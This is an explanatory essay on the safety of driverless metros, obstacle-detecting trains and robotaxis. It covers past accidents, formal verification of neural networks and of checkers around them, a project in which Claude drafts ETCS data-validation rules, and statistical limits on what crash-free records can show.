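The least explained of these accidents also injured the most people. On 5 October 1993, an automatic train on Osaka's New Tram line overran its stopping point at the Suminoekoen terminus and hit the buffer, injuring 215 people. These details come from the Japanese transport ministry's list of serious railway accidents, which records no deaths and gives no cause. The fault could have been in the brakes, the wiring or the software, so the accident can't show whether proof would have helped.

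The line had run unattended since October 1991. It reopened the month after the crash with an attendant on every train and did not run unattended again until February 2000.

People have sometimes overlooked the Osaka accident. After the Yokohama crash, The Quint's *14 Injured After Japan's Driverless Train Goes the Wrong Way* carried an AFP report that repeated a local media statement that the injuries were the first from an automated train accident in 30 years. The Osaka accident had happened less than 26 years earlier and had injured more than twelve times as many people. It is also no longer the only operational accident on an unattended line, since Yokohama's train was unattended and the passenger train in Kuala Lumpur was running automatically.

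Any safety record of driverless metros that counts Kobe's decades of safe service should also count the accidents in Osaka and Yokohama. Histories of driverless metros usually begin with the Kobe line, which opened in 1981, and the other two lines are the same kind of railway. Someone defending a claim of a nearly clean record might argue that the Osaka and Yokohama lines are not really metros, because both use short trains on rubber tyres and a full Osaka train holds only 166 people, but the same argument would exclude Kobe.

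Adding up the years since each line opened overstates how long trains have run with nobody on board. According to the ministry's panel papers, Kobe's first line opened in February 1981 but began unattended operation only in August 1982. The Yokohama line opened in 1989 and became unattended in 1994.

Lists of serious accidents can make the safety record look better than it is. Up to 2005, the ministry's list includes only accidents with at least five deaths or 100 casualties, plus a few comparable ones. After that, the threshold falls to five deaths or 50 casualties. The Yokohama crash injured 17 people, too few to meet either threshold, so the list may omit other accidents of that size.

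On 18 May 2026, a person died in an accident at Segar station on Singapore's driverless Bukit Panjang line. Members of parliament asked whether the system for detecting people on the track had worked properly and whether the authorities had finished assessing platform barriers, according to the Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Safety Measures on Train Platforms Following Fatal Incident at Segar LRT Station* (2026). The investigation was still open on 10 September, when the ministry published its *Update on Investigations into Fatal Segar LRT Station Accident* (2026). It is too early to say whether the automatic system contributed to the death.

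### Is there a pattern?

The three crashes with a known cause resulted from a broken wire, a faulty circuit that maintenance workers missed, and staff mistakes while recovering a failed train, not from errors in the rules for keeping trains apart. Failures often occurred at an *interface*, where one part of the system relies on what another part reports. Yokohama's station equipment relied on a report that did not come from the motors, and Kuala Lumpur's controllers relied on their belief about where the driver had gone.

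This fits Bonvoisin's view that the whole system is harder to master than its software. If so, further proofs of the same programs would add little safety, and engineers would do better to analyse broken wires, test sensors in service and rehearse recovery from breakdowns.

But software errors have also caused collisions. During tests of a new signalling system in Hong Kong, two trains entered a crossover at Central station at the same time and collided. EMSD, the government department that investigated, found that a programming error had left a standby computer without the data for the crossover, so automatic train protection did not work there. Two trains also collided at Joo Koon station in Singapore on 15 November 2017. The root cause was a "software logic issue" in a new communications-based train control system, according to the Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply by Minister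 for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*.

Both lines have drivers, so these collisions are not part of the safety record of unattended trains. But they involve the kind of protection that unattended trains use, and proof looks most useful in these cases. In Hong Kong, for example, engineers could have tried to prove that a standby computer always has the same track data as the one it replaces. They would have had to model the switch between computers, and EMSD considered the arrangement with a third computer unusual.

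Three crashes are also far too few to show that logic errors are rare. If such errors cause a share *s* of all crashes, the chance that three randomly chosen crashes include none is (1 − *s*)³. Even if logic errors caused half of all crashes, this would happen one time in eight. By the usual 95% standard, three crashes without a logic error are compatible with any share up to about 63%. These three were not chosen at random either, and only two happened on unattended lines.

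Even a much longer list with the same pattern would not prove that formal verification works. A railway has far more wires, sensors and procedures than lines of proved code, so most failures might occur outside the code even if proving the code had no benefit. None of these investigations described the software involved as formally proved, so they show at most that the protection logic was not to blame on those occasions, which is weaker than showing that verified logic is reliable.

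A single crash, in Yokohama, disproved the assumption that a train must be safe if each device follows its own specification. Driverless trains' good safety record may have made the danger harder to foresee. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, the designers failed to consider it partly because no unattended train had ever run backwards before.

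## Can a component that learns from data be assured in the same way?

Railways are trying to run unattended trains on lines that they cannot fence off, which requires equipment that recognises obstacles on the track. Developers often build this equipment around neural networks, so these trains are a good test of whether the methods behind metro safety also work for learned components. The trains still have rails, automatic protection and the option of stopping, but one part of the system now follows rules learned from data instead of rules written by engineers.

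### Trains that detect obstacles

The latest German results come from AutomatedTrain, a research project that ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about €42 million of public funding. Siemens fitted a regional train with sensors, a digital map and software that can sound the horn, brake or alert the control centre. At a test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath, the train prepared itself for service and drove from its siding to a platform without a driver, at up to 40 km/h, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026). On the Stuttgart suburban network, the project tested a Bosch obstacle detector in *shadow mode*, running in the background with no control over the brakes. A driver drove that train because it is not authorised to run driverless on the public network (Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection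 System* (2026)).

The driverless runs support the claim that a train can drive itself between a depot and a platform at low speed on a test site. In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, Marc Ludwig, who runs Siemens Mobility's rail infrastructure business, drew the broader conclusion that "fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible". Stopping distance rises steeply with speed. With the delay and braking rate from the earlier stopping-distance example, a train needs about 84 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 620 metres from 120 km/h. At the higher speed, the detector would have to recognise a person more than half a kilometre away, when the person fills only a few pixels of the picture.

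A Czech pilot project has gone further in one respect by carrying passengers. DW's *Europe's first driverless train launched in Czech Republic* (2025) describes a train that runs on 24 km of open railway and uses AI to control traction and braking and to detect obstacles.

France's rail safety authority, EPSF (2024), wrote that the industry envisages using learned models to read trackside signals for driverless trains, but that such models raise new problems in demonstrating their safety. Those problems remained in October 2026, when the survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* described the lack of certification as a major barrier to neural networks in safety-critical railway equipment.

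### Nobody can specify a person in pixels

The proof for line 14 compared a program with exact statements about numbers in a computer, such as *p* ≠ *q* for two trains in different blocks. A camera picture is also a set of numbers, usually three for each pixel. To specify a detector in the same way, an engineer would need a formula that is true of every set of numbers showing a person on the track and false of every other set. Nobody has such a formula, because people crouch, carry umbrellas and stand half hidden behind posts, and each case produces different numbers. If somebody did find one, the railway could run it directly instead of the network.

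*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three things a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a property to prove. All three are difficult to provide for a learned component on a street. The network has a huge number of parameters, it may be impossible even to list what matters about rush-hour traffic, and there is no obvious way to state "recognises humans" as a property to prove.

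To get round this, they propose specifying the whole vehicle instead of the network. For example, a moving car should keep a minimum distance from any object. This requirement is easy to write down and does not mention machine learning. But a proof that the car meets it has to connect the objects on the road with the objects in the computer's memory, just as the two-train proof had to assume that *p* and *q* matched the real trains. Engineers would have to assume that the detector reports every object, which is the claim they need to establish.

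The same difficulty arises with railway standards. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, a presentation from the International Union of Railways (UIC), points out that each piece of software must match a detailed specification, but the algorithm a neural network learns in training is unknown by design.

The rest of the train may also have no way to detect the mistake. Siemens says its safety platform puts the train into a safe state after any malfunction, but a network that fails to detect a person in dark clothing has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. The computer has carried out the network's calculation correctly and produced a wrong answer. Line 14's coded processor would not have caught this either, because it checks only that the computer runs the program as written.

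### What neural-network verification can prove

A trained network is still a fixed mathematical function, so people can prove some things about it. They often try to prove *local robustness*. If the network classifies a picture *x* as an obstacle, local robustness means that it gives the same answer for every picture whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most a chosen small number *ε*.

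A simple detector might have only two pixels, *a* and *b*, and report an obstacle when 2*a* − *b* is greater than 1. If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.2, the score is 1.2. Changing each pixel by up to 0.05 can lower the score by at most 0.15, to 1.05, so the detector will report an obstacle for every picture in that range. This proof covers infinitely many pictures without testing any of them. If the pixels may change by up to 0.1, the score can fall to 0.9, so the same claim is false, and the attempt to prove it produces a counterexample, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3.

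A real network has many layers of such sums, and commonly replaces negative results with zero before passing them on. Each of these steps acts as a switch, and *n* switches can have up to 2ⁿ settings, which is more than a million billion for 50 switches. Verification tools can rule out many settings at once, but Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) note in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* that these techniques are difficult to apply to large networks in practice.

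Even a successful proof shows only that slight noise cannot change the network's answer for one picture. That answer may still be wrong, since a network can robustly classify a picture of a person as clear track. If the person takes a step to the left, many pixels change by far more than *ε*, and the proof no longer applies. A thousand such proofs cover only slight variations of a thousand pictures, and the next picture of a person on the track will probably not be among them.

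Verification can prove more when the network's inputs are measured quantities. Suppose a network receives a train's speed and its distance from the next limit, and chooses how hard to brake. An engineer can require it to brake fully whenever that distance is shorter than the stopping distance, and then try to prove that it does. Some learned components can therefore have a specification. The main difficulty is with components that recognise things in images, which a train needs when it runs on unfenced track.

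### How rare does a miss have to be?

Without a proof, engineers have to argue from error rates. Suppose a detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a train meets one obstacle every 1,000 hours. The detector will then make one dangerous miss per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. That rate is 100 to 1,000 times too high for SIL 4.

The railway could improve the detector until it missed no more than one obstacle in 100,000, or it could use fences and platform doors to keep obstacles off the track. A metro can manage with a mediocre detector because so few obstacles get past these barriers. If they reduced obstacles to one per million hours, the original detector would make one dangerous miss per billion hours, which is at the strict end of SIL 4.

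SIL 4 may, however, be stricter than obstacle detection needs. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) use a limit of 10⁻⁷ hazardous failures per hour for freight trains, which corresponds to SIL 3. They argue that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would, and they cite a German research project that also considered SIL 3 the strictest level needed. Even under this limit, the failure rate of the detector in the example would be ten times too high.

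An operator could also argue that the detector needs only to match a human driver, who has no SIL rating and often cannot stop in time. That standard is reasonable for replacing a driver, but an operator who adopts it claims much less for the detector than railways claim for automatic train protection.

### Six detectors instead of one

Gleirscher and colleagues tried to reach their target by combining unreliable detectors. They designed a module with two channels, one using a neural network and the other a conventional image-processing program. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. A train would carry three such modules and brake unless all three reported a clear track, so an obstacle would go unreported only if all six channels missed it.

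They assumed that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the train encounters an obstacle, or conditions that spoil the pictures, twice a day. If the misses are independent, the calculation is short:

- Both channels of one module miss an obstacle with probability 0.04² = 0.0016.
- All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion.
- With two encounters every 24 hours, this gives about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses per hour, nearly 300 times better than the target.

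One module would not be enough. The paper puts the module's rate at 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, although the paper's inputs give about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Both figures are hundreds of times above the target, and the error does not affect the result for three modules.

The final figure depends almost entirely on the six channels missing obstacles independently of one another. Suppose that one obstacle in 10,000 is nearly impossible for any camera system to pick out, such as a grey object on grey stones at dusk, and that all six channels miss it. The system then misses obstacles at a rate of at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 83 times the target, and adding more channels of the same kind will not bring the rate below that. To meet the target, fewer than about one obstacle in 830,000 can be this hard to see, and showing that would take a very large test.

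Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether two channels are independent. Engineers record which pixels were essential to each channel's decision and check whether the two sets are related. They argue that channels relying on unrelated parts of the picture will also make unrelated mistakes, but two programs can use different pixels and still both fail when the whole picture has poor contrast. Radar and laser sensors would be a better safeguard because they fail in different conditions from cameras, and Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding them to reduce the risk further.

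They also propose a way to look for kinds of obstacle that a network always misses. Engineers group pictures of obstacles that the network treats alike into classes, then draw pictures at random from a large collection until they have covered every class. If they keep drawing for long enough without finding an obstacle outside the known classes, they can conclude with a chosen level of confidence that no unknown class is common. This takes fewer pictures than counting misses, but the collection must contain the same variety of obstacles as the railway. For example, engineers can't discover this way that the network misses a fallen kite on the track if the collection has no pictures of one.

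More detectors also mean more false alarms. If each of the six channels raised one every 100 hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about once every 17 hours. On a metro run under the British guidance, an authorised person would have to approve each restart.

Another obstacle is that EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy as protection against random hardware faults but does not cover mistakes that come from training. Gleirscher and colleagues would therefore also rely on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which covers such mistakes.

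### Checking the network's answer

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A sudoku may take an hour to complete but only a minute to check. *Certified control* applies this idea to perception. The network gives an answer with enough evidence for a much simpler program to check it, so engineers have to prove only the simple program correct. Henon credits the idea to a 2021 article by Daniel Jackson and colleagues at MIT.

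CLEARSY tried this for UIC on the problem of deciding how much track is free ahead of a train. The system works in four steps:

1. A neural network examines the picture from one camera and proposes the path of the track.
2. A checker looks for rails along both sides of this path in the picture from a second camera.
3. The checker confirms that the two lines could be rails, which means that they are parallel, 1,435 mm apart, and have bends and slopes that a railway could have.
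4. The checker calculates the distance to the end of the confirmed path. If it cannot confirm a path, the distance is zero.

For safety, the reported distance must always be shorter than the actual free distance. The checker's task is precisely defined, so engineers can write a specification for it. Lecomte (2025) reports in *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* that the checker could be developed with the B method and run on a safety-grade computer.

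CLEARSY trained the network on only 650 pictures from a train-driving game, and it reached an accuracy of about 90%. That would be far too low for a detector working alone, but in this design the checker should reject any wrong path, so the network's errors should only cause unnecessary stops. Safety therefore "relies solely on the controller", according to CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026).

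The checker still has to interpret a picture, and its proof needs an assumption about what pictures can show. Henon states this assumption as the condition that only free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart in front of the train. Engineers can write this condition because rails, unlike people, have a fixed shape.

But visible rails do not guarantee that the train's path is clear. A main-line train is about three metres wide, roughly twice the distance between the rails, so somebody standing just outside them could be in its way without hiding either rail from a camera in the middle of the train. A small animal lying between the rails might not hide them either. In both cases, the checker could work exactly as proved and still report free track. Engineers could require it to confirm that the whole space the train will pass through is empty, but empty space, unlike rails,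 has no regular shape to look for.

Neither Henon nor Lecomte presents the system as a finished product. It used ordinary cameras without zoom, which made it inaccurate at long distances, and Lecomte's work did not address the full certification process. Henon concludes that the method suits problems that are easier to verify than to solve. Finding the rails fits that description, but confirming that nobody is near them may not.

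### Putting a proved controller around the network

Engineers can also limit a network's effects with a *safety filter*, or safety shield. This controller overrides any command that would take the system out of a set of states proved to be safe. Hess, Piscol and colleagues argue in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (2026) that learned controllers in open environments need this kind of protection.

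Automatic train protection on metros already works much like a safety filter. It would override a neural network that drove the train just as it overrides ordinary driving software. This works because the protection equipment gets its information from sources other than the driving system. A filter could not check an obstacle detector in the same way, because the detector supplies the information the filter would need.

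Gruteser and colleagues tested a shield and a checker together on a related problem, in which a train has to recognise signals as it moves through a freight yard. They built a model of the yard in B and connected it to a real neural network. At each step of the simulation, the network received a picture from videos of the actual track that matched the train's position and the state of the signals.

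The shield used a map of the signals. It ignored any signal that the network reported in the wrong place, and stopped the train if the network reported nothing where a signal should be. The checker used conventional image processing to look for the expected shapes in each sign, and rejected the network's answer if it could not find them. Gruteser and colleagues ran each combination 500 times:

| Safeguards | Runs with no dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
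|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker only | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Shield only | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The perfect score achieved without safeguards is misleading because the network kept detecting stop signals that were not there, so the train stopped almost immediately and never reached a real signal.

With the shield alone, more than one run in six was still dangerous, and adding the checker made the result considerably worse. Gruteser and colleagues traced the problem to signals that changed. The network correctly recognised a proceed signal, which satisfied the shield, but the signal then changed to stop. The network could recognise the stop signal too, but the checker sometimes rejected this correct answer, and the train ran past the signal.

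These percentages do not predict accident rates on a real railway, because the yard was simple, its signals and other equipment changed unusually often, and the network was not very good. The reason for the failure matters more: the checker removed every false detection, but it also rejected true detections of stop signals, which is the dangerous mistake. When Gruteser and colleagues stopped applying the checker to stop signals, the share of safe runs rose to 80.4%, about the same as with the shield alone.

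The shield also had the advantage that signals have fixed positions, so a map can reveal when the network has missed one. An obstacle detector lacks this check for people, because no map can show where they will walk onto the track. AutomatedTrain's digital map helps its software recognise fixed objects such as masts, which prevents unnecessary braking, but it cannot reveal a person whom the sensors missed.

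### Language models that write railway rules

Railway engineers have also begun to use learned systems to help with proofs. CLEARSY has connected Atelier B to generative AI that writes proof scripts, the instructions that guide Atelier B through a difficult lemma (CLEARSY, *Formal Methods for Safety Critical Systems*, 2024). This use is fairly safe because Atelier B still has to carry out the proof, so a bad script wastes time but should not make a false lemma pass.

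A mistake in the statement to be proved is more serious. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a CLEARSY project in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafts rules for checking track data. The data are for the European Train Control System (ETCS), which protects trains on main lines. Errors in such data can be dangerous. In 2019, a French high-speed train under ETCS went through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. The investigators recommended that people who assess how ETCS data are checked use tools including formal proof tools.

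Claude writes each rule in B's mathematical language. One rule requires any two beacons in the same group to be at least five metres apart. A solver then tests every relevant pair in the data and reports any that are too close. An engineer also has to review the rule before the project keeps it.

Lecomte and Germain tried 42 rules on data in which they had planted errors. Seven rules detected violations, all of which had been planted. Another 28 detected none, and the other seven had nothing to check. The project still covers only a small part of ETCS. Of 147 rules taken from the specifications, the system could check 43 using its model of the track, and Claude and the engineers had written 22 of these by July 2026. The results of the human review are still to come.

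In their main example of a caught mistake, Claude produced a correctly formatted file describing a simulated journey, but the simulator rejected it because it lacked a digital fingerprint. The simulator requires one in every file, so this does not show that the tools would catch a misunderstanding about railways. Claude also made errors more closely related to railways, including confusing positions on one section of track with positions along the whole line. Either the tools or a reviewer caught these.

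The solver can show that the data satisfy a rule, but not that the rule correctly expresses the standard. If Claude wrote a minimum spacing of four metres instead of five, the solver would accept beacons that are too close together. A person has to compare the rule with the original text, as Matra's engineers did on line 14. Drafting with a language model is faster, so reviewers could receive more rules than they can check carefully.

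Even so, a language model is easier to control here than a neural network on a train. The model finishes its work before any train uses the data, engineers can read its text output, and nobody has to decide within seconds whether to trust it. Demand for such help may grow, because EN 50716, the successor to EN 50128, highly recommends formal methods at every safety integrity level.

### How robotaxi developers argue for safety

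Robotaxi developers cannot prove that their cars will recognise every pedestrian, so they make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. It might begin with the claim that a car is safe enough to carry passengers in Phoenix, then divide this into claims about its brakes, pedestrian detection, remote assistance and so on, each of which needs its own evidence.

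Railways use safety cases too. For a line like Paris line 14, part of the evidence can be a mathematical proof, whereas the evidence for a car's perception comes mainly from tests, simulation and driving. A gap in a proof usually leaves a lemma that nobody can prove, but a hazard missing from a safety case may leave no trace, so the case needs critical readers who did not write it.

ANSI/UL 4600 gives developers practical guidance on what a safety case should cover, including learned components. But as Gleirscher and colleagues point out, it sets no numerical limits like those for SIL 4. Developers have to choose a target and defend it, so two companies could follow the same standard and accept different levels of risk. In rail research, *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) offered a checker as a step towards meeting UL 4600, but described full certification as "currently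 out of reach".

The operational design domain partly replaces a metro's fence, because it limits the situations that the safety case has to cover. A developer can exclude snow or fast roads, for example, and a regulator can exclude more later, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving. Some of these limits are easy to enforce. A car can compare its position with a map and stay off roads outside its domain, and engineers could prove that its software always does so. Weather limits are harder to enforce, because if fog forms during a journey, the car has to detect that it has left its domain using some of the same sensors that the fog has impaired.

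Seshia and colleagues suggest that designers look for assumptions that a vehicle can check while it is running. A car limited to dry roads, for example, would need a reliable way to detect a wet one. Engineers could then test an assumption that was previously hidden, but the car would also have one more thing to perceive correctly.

Simulation lets developers test situations that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a van. They can repeat the scene with the child a little faster or the van a little closer. If the simulator gives the car the child's exact position, the test covers the car's decisions but not its perception. To test perception, the simulator has to produce camera, radar and laser data realistic enough to cause the same mistakes as real sensor data. Gruteser and colleagues consider simulation useful for an early assessment, but note that a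 simulator's validity is difficult to verify.

Like RATP's tests of SACEM, simulated tests cover only the situations that a person or program has generated. Developers therefore also rely on driving in real traffic, which produces situations that nobody thought of.

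## How much does a long clean record prove, and about which system?

Metro operators and robotaxi companies both point to long periods without a serious accident. We can easily use such a period to calculate an upper limit on how often a system fails. Deciding which system the limit applies to is harder, because software, equipment and surroundings can all change during that period.

### The rule of three

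Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, and failures are independent. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure is *e* to the power −*λn*. Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, which happens when *λn* exceeds the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The highest rate compatible with the record by this standard is therefore about 3/*n* per hour.

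This figure is called the 95% upper bound. After 3,000 hours without a failure, for example, the bound is one failure per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 hours are too few to show it.

A fleet of 1,000 unattended trains, each running 20 hours a day for 40 years, would run for 292 million hours in total. If their protection equipment never failed dangerously, the bound on its dangerous failure rate would be about one in 97 million hours, roughly the weakest rate that SIL 4 allows. To lower the bound to the strict end of SIL 4, one in a billion hours, the fleet would have to run without a dangerous failure for about 410 years.

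The real record is weaker than this imaginary one because most driverless lines are fairly new and there have been crashes. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. The SIL 4 limit is also on dangerous failures, which are more common than crashes. In Washington, a track circuit failed to detect trains for five days before two of them collided. If one dangerous failure in ten leads to a crash, a crash-free record gives a bound on dangerous failures that is ten times weaker than its bound on crashes.

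Metro engineers therefore could not have learned from experience alone that their protection equipment was good enough, and the first lines opened with no passenger record. Their confidence had to come mainly from design features such as fences, door interlocks and trains that stop when information is missing, and on some lines also from proof. Years of service could then reveal design mistakes, as they did in Yokohama.

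Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation applied the same formula to miles driven by cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

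Their abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, concludes that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before they release the cars. Waymo solved the problem of time by carrying passengers while it accumulated the miles. According to Waymo's published safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its recent pace of about 17 million a month, it would have passed 275 million in July. But the formula requires miles without a death, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes.

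### Testing for very rare failures

Computer scientists had faced the same problem with software for aircraft and other safety-critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that nobody could measure the extremely low failure rates such software needs. Three billion hours of testing would take one computer about 342,000 years, or a thousand computers about 342 years, and the tests would have to resemble real use throughout.

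Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the computer selects an output by majority vote. The calculated failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but showing that they fail independently takes about as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly. The railway design with six obstacle detectors has the same weakness.

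*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how well a clean record predicts future reliability. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the failure rate starts by treating every rate as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). That chance is one half when *s* equals *t*, so 40 clean years for the imaginary metro fleet would give only even odds of another 40.

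That sounds too pessimistic for a well-designed railway, because its engineers start with some idea of the failure rate. But Littlewood and Strigini doubted that proof or careful development could fill the gap completely. Good methods make failures less likely, but there was no accepted way to use them to justify a failure probability as small as one in a billion.

### Starting with some confidence

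A later paper, Strigini and Povyakalo's *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), offers a partial answer. It starts with a probability *p* that the software has no dangerous fault, assumes nothing about the failure rate if there is such a fault, and calculates the worst case.

A fairly small amount of initial confidence that the software has no faults makes a large difference. For someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is one half. If *p*, the initial probability that the software has no faults, is 50%, that chance is at least 83%, and if *p* is 90%, it is at least 97%. The chance of nine more such periods is only 10% with no idea of the rate, but at least 90% if *p* is 90%. This is because a clean record has already made high failure rates unlikely, and software without a fault will not start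 to fail as it ages.

The result is only as reliable as the initial probability, which people tend to set too high. Ordinary validation missed unsafe bugs in SACEM and in the later Paris systems that RATP checked by proof. An engineer who was 90% sure, based on that validation, that there was no dangerous fault would have been wrong in every case. A proof justifies a higher *p*, though not 100%, since the specification may be wrong. The hardware needs separate treatment because it wears out.

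For a neural network that recognises pedestrians, *p* is practically zero, because its developers know that it will sometimes miss a person and hope only that this is rare. Almost all the confidence in it must therefore come from tests and the driving record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. They started with some confidence that the failure rate was low, instead of zero, and found that the number of miles needed depends heavily on that initial confidence.

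### Which version has the record?

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, so the hours must come from one version of the system, in one environment, with the same standard of maintenance. Paris line 14 came unusually close to meeting these conditions. Bonvoisin reported no change to its protection software between 1998 and 2016, but the line was extended and its equipment aged.

A record from a single system is also short. If line 14 had 20 trains running 18 hours a day, to use round numbers, they would have run for about 2.4 million hours in total over 18 years. The upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures would then be one per 790,000 hours, more than 100 times too high for SIL 4. An engineer can have many hours from a mixture of systems or far fewer from a single one, but neither record is enough on its own.

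Companies update driving software much more often than metro software, and each update could introduce a new fault. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the original version's failure rate is below some limit, and 99% sure that each update is no worse than the version before it. In the worst case, the engineer can be only 85% sure after ten updates that the limit still holds, and only 45% sure after 50. Most updates presumably improve the software, however. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One*.

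After a system changes, engineers can repeat a proof but not 18 years of service. Bonvoisin reported that RATP's proof method cost about as much as conventional validation the first time and much less when a supplier changed the software. Carmakers can similarly rerun simulations and recorded situations. Waymo evaluates every new version before release and bases its judgement that the version is safe enough on this evaluation, not on the published crash record.

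Waymo pools all its software versions in its crash statistics because splitting the miles by version would make each result less certain. It points out that researchers do the same for other safety equipment, often combining data on automatic emergency brakes from several manufacturers. Pooling is a sensible way to measure whether a technology has reduced crashes so far, but years of good driving by earlier versions could hide the effect of a bad update.

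This does not appear to have happened on a large scale. At the end of 2025, after about 170 million miles, Waymo estimated that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Six months and 101 million miles later, the cumulative figure was still 82%, so the reduction in the new miles must also have been close to 82%. Waymo's cars now drive enough miles that the company could publish separate injury figures for each half-year, which would test this directly.

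A stable average can still hide a particular fault. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis were recalled in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. The cars were unreliable in this situation despite hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and a repair creates a new version with a shorter record.

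Schneier on Security describes two opposing arguments that compare driverless cars with medicine. A neurosurgeon wrote in the New York Times that researchers stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Someone who co-wrote *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* replied, in effect, that regulators would halt a drug trial with so many deaths. The second argument needs a comparison, because patients also die in successful trials, and researchers judge a drug against a control group. Neither argument accounts for a drug's formula staying the same throughout its trial.

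### Adding up different metro lines

Combining the hours of many metro lines gives a much longer record, but that record only measures their average failure rate. Suppose that line A has run for 99 million hours and line B for 1 million, both without a failure. Their average rate is below about 3 failures per 100 million hours. Line B alone could still fail as often as 3 times per million hours, because its record is too short to rule out a rate that high. Line A's record is evidence about line B only if there is reason to think the two are alike.

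Siemens has reused parts of its proved models from one metro to the next, so a long record on one line is some evidence about the shared parts. It is not evidence about another line's track data, in which RATP found many errors, or about that line's wiring and maintenance. For example, the lines in Yokohama and Kobe were the same kind of railway, but the wire that wore through was on one type of train.

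Even two lines in the same city may have little software in common. By 2016 Ansaldo had supplied the trackside computer for Paris line 3, while Thales had supplied signalling computers for lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. RATP designed a control system called Octys, in which one supplier's equipment can replace equivalent equipment from another. Bonvoisin wrote that this interchangeability made it very difficult to guarantee that the safety argument was complete. A trackside computer and an onboard computer from different suppliers might each have a good record with other equipment and still interpret the same message differently.

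Pooling records across metros is more useful for a broad question, such as whether cities that removed train staff have had more accidents than cities that kept them. A city choosing a new line could reasonably start from the pooled average, but it would then need evidence about the specific equipment it planned to buy.

Pooling the records of robotaxi companies is riskier still. Cruise operated on some of the same San Francisco streets as Waymo. In 2023 another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise ended driverless operations that October. Understanding AI reports that Baidu's Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government does not release crash data, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. Tesla redacts most of the important details in its American crash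 reports.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes enough for outsiders to check many of its results. Its comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, up to June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
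| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The first row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but if the benchmark is right, a count that low would be unlikely if the true reduction were smaller than about 87%. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93%, with cyclists by 86% and with motorcyclists by 82%.

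Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records in the same areas and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure because NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

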